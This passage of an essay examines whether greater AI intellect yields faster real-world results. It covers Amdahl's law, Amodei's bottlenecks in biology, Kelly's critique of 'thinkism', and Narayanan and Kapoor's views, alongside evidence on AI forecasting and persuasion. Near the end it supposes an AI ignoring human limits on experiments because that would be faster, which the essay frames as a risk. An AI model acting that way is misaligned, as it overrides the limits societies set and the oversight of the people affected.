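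In 2026, an AI found the core of a method for 3-SAT that overturned a central assumption of computer science (section 2), and another disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, contrary to what most experts expected (section 3). No human specialist had managed either. These results rule out the simplest version of the worry, that models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people have told them.

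These results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent new concepts. The unit distance proof applied a theory that specialists already knew to a new problem. The 3-SAT method was new, but people had already defined the problem and how to measure a solution's speed. Clear evidence against the barrier would require an AI to introduce an idea that mathematicians then found useful for many other problems, as they did with calculus. Even that would not test the part of Lerchner's argument about the physical world, because mathematicians can invent concepts without observing anything.

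AlphaZero is also evidence against a general limit on machines, since it developed its own understanding of chess without studying human games. But people gave it the board, the pieces and the definition of winning, whereas a scientist has to work out which features of the world matter.

If the barrier is real, individual AIs might remain close to the level of the best human scientists. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of them could still outperform human organisations, so the stronger claim would depend on how well the copies work together. They also suggest that AIs might get past the barrier by learning directly from sensors and experiments, though their progress would then depend partly on how long the experiments take.

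## When does greater intellect produce greater results in the world?

An AI could outthink every human expert and still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a regulator to reply. Assumption 6 is that its intellect would produce results despite such delays. Whether it would depends on how much of a job is thinking, and on how much time better thinking can save on the rest.

### Amdahl's law

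In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation can't save more time than that part took. The bottlenecks in sections 5 and 7 follow the same arithmetic. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With infinitely fast thought, this comes to 1/(1 − *p*). A project that is 30% thinking would go 1.43 times as fast, and one that is 90% thinking would go ten times as fast.

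The shares of thinking in this table are invented, but they show how much the type of project matters.

| Project | Share that is thinking | Speed-up if thought is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thought is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 98% | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software for a hospital | 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| New drug | 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Almost all the work of proving a theorem is thinking, and a computer can check the result. A hospital that wants new software also has to find out what its nurses need, try the program on a ward and train the staff. Most of a new drug's development takes place in laboratories and in patients. Sumner's 11-day translation of a large program (section 2) was more like a proof than like the hospital's software, because the old program already specified what the new one had to do.

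The standard for superintelligence in section 1 requires an AI to do ten years of a large group's work in a year or less. If faster thinking were the AI's only advantage, it could meet that standard only on projects where thinking takes up at least 90% of the group's time. Delays such as waiting for patients' results in a drug trial would reduce the AI's lead over human groups, but wouldn't put it behind them, since they have to wait too.

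Better decisions can shorten the slow part of a project, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose that one drug candidate in ten works, each trial takes five years, and a company can afford one trial at a time. The company would wait an average of 50 years for a success. If an AI chose candidates so well that one in two worked, the average wait would fall to ten years, even though each trial would still take five.

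### A growing queue of untested ideas

Testing already seems to hold back some of the gains from AI in science. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, so someone who used to work 40 hours could finish the same work in about 33, which is 1.2 times as fast. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

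A laboratory still gains something from having more ideas than it can test. If it can test ten a month and now has fifteen to choose from, it can drop the five least promising. How much it gains depends on how well a human or an AI can identify those five.

Medicine has one of the longest waits. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), reports that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last and largest before approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026. In it, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Even if AI had done all the earlier work in an afternoon, patients would still have to wait those years.

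### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. More pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence may be of little use to a project that lacks something else. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
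- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many useful changes.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

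Chaos limits how far better measurements can extend a forecast. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because the error takes about ten more doublings to grow as large as before.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time. It might replace an animal experiment with one in a dish, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of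 the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.

CRISPR is good evidence that a missing idea sometimes holds up progress in biology more than a missing experiment does. But such cases are easy to pick out afterwards. A biologist in the 1980s would have had to choose among these ideas and others that looked equally promising but led nowhere, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed.

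Amodei's estimate implies a tenfold speed-up, which faster thought alone could produce only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time spent on biological research. He also relies on parallel work. Ten laboratories can make ten times as many discoveries as one, even if each discovery takes as long as before, although somebody has to build and staff them. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* accepts the estimate as a goal but argues that reaching it will require much faster experiments and better data.

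He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time. A programme that needs 12 successive two-month animal experiments takes two years even if planning takes no time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because that leaves time for several rounds of experiments and much more work could run in parallel.

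Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But a vaccine trial in a pandemic produces results quickly because many people catch the disease within weeks. Scarring of the lungs develops slowly, so a trial of even a very good drug for it takes longer.

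In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he kept the same definition of powerful AI, which requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The interview supports his view of how fast models improve, but it offers little evidence about his estimate for biology, which counts only from the time powerful AI exists.

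Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks he describes. That is a fair reason to leave the upper end of the estimate open, but not to expect any particular bottleneck to disappear.

### Can thought replace experiments?

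In *The AI Cargo Cult*, which appears in section 2 under another title, Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn what happens to subatomic particles.

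He is right that some facts are missing from the literature, but he understates what reading can achieve. Swanson's fish-oil discovery (section 3) supports both points, because reading was enough to find the idea but only a trial could show whether it worked.

Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body itself. But many questions need very little detail. A laptop can calculate where Jupiter will be in a thousand years almost at once, because it can treat the planet as a single point. Researchers don't know in advance which details a model of a living cell can leave out, so they have to find out by comparing the model with real cells.

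Kelly also accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, partly by asking questions no human would ask. So he and Amodei disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both expect faster science but not instant cures, though only Amodei tries to quantify the speed-up.

### What would limit even a superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might never cure ageing or restore the climate. They discuss limits set by physics, processes that run in real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. Amodei also lists the first two.

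Moving matter takes machines, and building machines takes other machines. If a robot factory needed a year to build a copy of itself, one factory would become 1,024 after ten years. A much cleverer designer couldn't produce that many in the first week. To speed up growth, it would have to find a design that copies itself faster, then build the first one with the equipment already available.

Lacking information is different from lacking intelligence. No amount of reasoning will recover the contents of a burned letter that left no other trace, and a doctor can't deduce an allergy that nobody has tested for. When the AI can't deduce a fact from what it already knows, it has to look, ask or run a test.

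Computational complexity concerns how much calculation a problem needs. If the only known method takes 2^*n* steps for *n* variables, a computer a million times faster can handle just 20 more variables in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. A better method might help more than faster hardware does.

A supposed limit of this kind can turn out to be wrong. Computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, until AI systems refuted it in October 2026 (section 2). The refutation had a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Arguments that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the problems may still be out of reach. A method that takes 2^√*n* steps would be far faster than an exponential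 one, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2^100 steps, more than a million trillion trillion.

In early December 2026, it was still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (*Quanta Magazine*, *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*). Even if the answer is no, many practical problems will remain manageable. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need the shortest possible route for its vans if it can find one within 1% of the shortest.

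Logical limits are firmer because mathematicians have proved them. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. An AI is a program, so this applies to it however intelligent it becomes. But it could answer the question for almost every program that anyone wants to run. Of all these limits, the time that real-world processes take and the need to move matter probably affect a hospital or a factory most.

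### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and institutions. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power. For example, a system that could run a hospital well has no power over one until somebody gives it the job. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think societies can stop even very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

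"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will be slow to give AI jobs in which mistakes can do serious harm, and they have good reason to be. The company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

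Adoption can also be slow when nobody's life is at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they saw larger gains.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a good reply about AI's capability, but Assumption 6 is about results, and an idea that a hospital won't adopt for 20 years has no results there until then.

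Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* answers that this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, human advice had stopped helping the best programs by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but treat it as an exception, because speed, which matters little in most other work, is so important there.

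### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in two skills: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at either one, which makes their view testable. They think most of the remaining error in good forecasts comes from chance, which greater intelligence can't remove.

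Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it occurs, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions and found that the best ones scored better than the human crowd but clearly worse than superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a modest gap between models and superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, where the best model scored 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached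 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of the systems, Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters on ForecastBench gave their answers in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point, and it is correct, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions had outcomes so far, and that most of these concerned the near future.

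Another test is whether forecasters can improve on prediction market prices. Epoch AI explains that some of ForecastBench's questions come from such markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the market price supplied with the question, and none reliably did better. Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. A few apparent winners would have been weak evidence of skill, since about 5% of the forecasters, or 26, could pass an ordinary statistical test by luck.

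AI also comes close to the best human forecasters in live contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in a recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, and an AI came third. On a scale where GPT-4 scores zero, the post puts the best AI systems at about 31 and top professionals at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up in about six months.

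Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for AI to match human forecasters, so the test is whether AI now pulls clearly ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance of that at about 70%, but doesn't expect a dramatic lead. For events that a market gave a 50% chance and that then happened, the best possible forecaster would have given an average chance of between 54% and 62%. Even 54% would be useful, because a well-calibrated forecaster could get that average by sorting questions the market put at 50% into two equal groups, one with a 64% chance of happening and the other with 36%.

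An AI can also achieve more than a human forecaster without being more accurate. One AI forecast for the blog Astral Codex Ten took five minutes, drew on 212 sources and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of an AI forecasting company told the blog that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He did not expect to repeat it, because his AI had already taken the limited amount of easy money there.

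Good forecasts also have to influence somebody. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about the chance of an American-Chinese treaty to slow down AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The blogger's own movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty. Although he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, he decided not to give up hope.

### Persuasion

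There is less evidence on persuasion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 controlled experiment in which GPT-4, given information about the person it was debating, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. That counts against the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasion in general. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests.

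Persuasion tests that asked people to give something up have mostly asked for something small. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an evaluation in which a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they note that people often donate anyway. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious evidence of danger, but they can't show whether a chatbot persuades better than a trained person. A direct test would have to push people towards real harm, which no ethics committee should approve, so the persuasion half of the prediction may stay unsettled for longer than the forecasting half.

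### Can a capable system get around the bottlenecks?

A very capable AI wouldn't be limited to today's methods. Amodei thinks of it as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and directs human assistants, and he objects to treating it as a tool for analysing other people's data. It might also find quicker experiments that answer the same questions.

Determining a protein's shape used to require long laboratory work, but AlphaFold can now predict many shapes in minutes. It learned to do this from a large collection of shapes that scientists had measured over decades, so the same approach will be slower in fields where nobody has collected comparable data.

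The reply is strongest for work that is digital from start to finish, such as mathematics, much of software and cyberattacks, because an AI can test its own ideas within seconds. Learning from practice can take much longer elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement for over two decades because developers had to limit crashes, which are dangerous in a way that lost chess games aren't.

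Ageing is a harder case because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker that shows much sooner whether a drug is slowing ageing. An AI could look for one without a long wait by checking which measurements in blood samples stored decades ago predicted a long life. But a marker that predicts long life may not cause it. Grey hair, for example, predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. Someone would still have to give people a drug that improves the marker and wait to see whether they live longer.

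Human constraints also limit what greater intellect can achieve, and some of them exist for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people or economies just so AI can learn faster. An AI that respected such limits would have to persuade people to change them. Ignoring them could be faster, which is why Amodei treats that case as a question of risk.

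Bottlenecks can also slow useful work more than harmful work. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. They also allow that even an AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.
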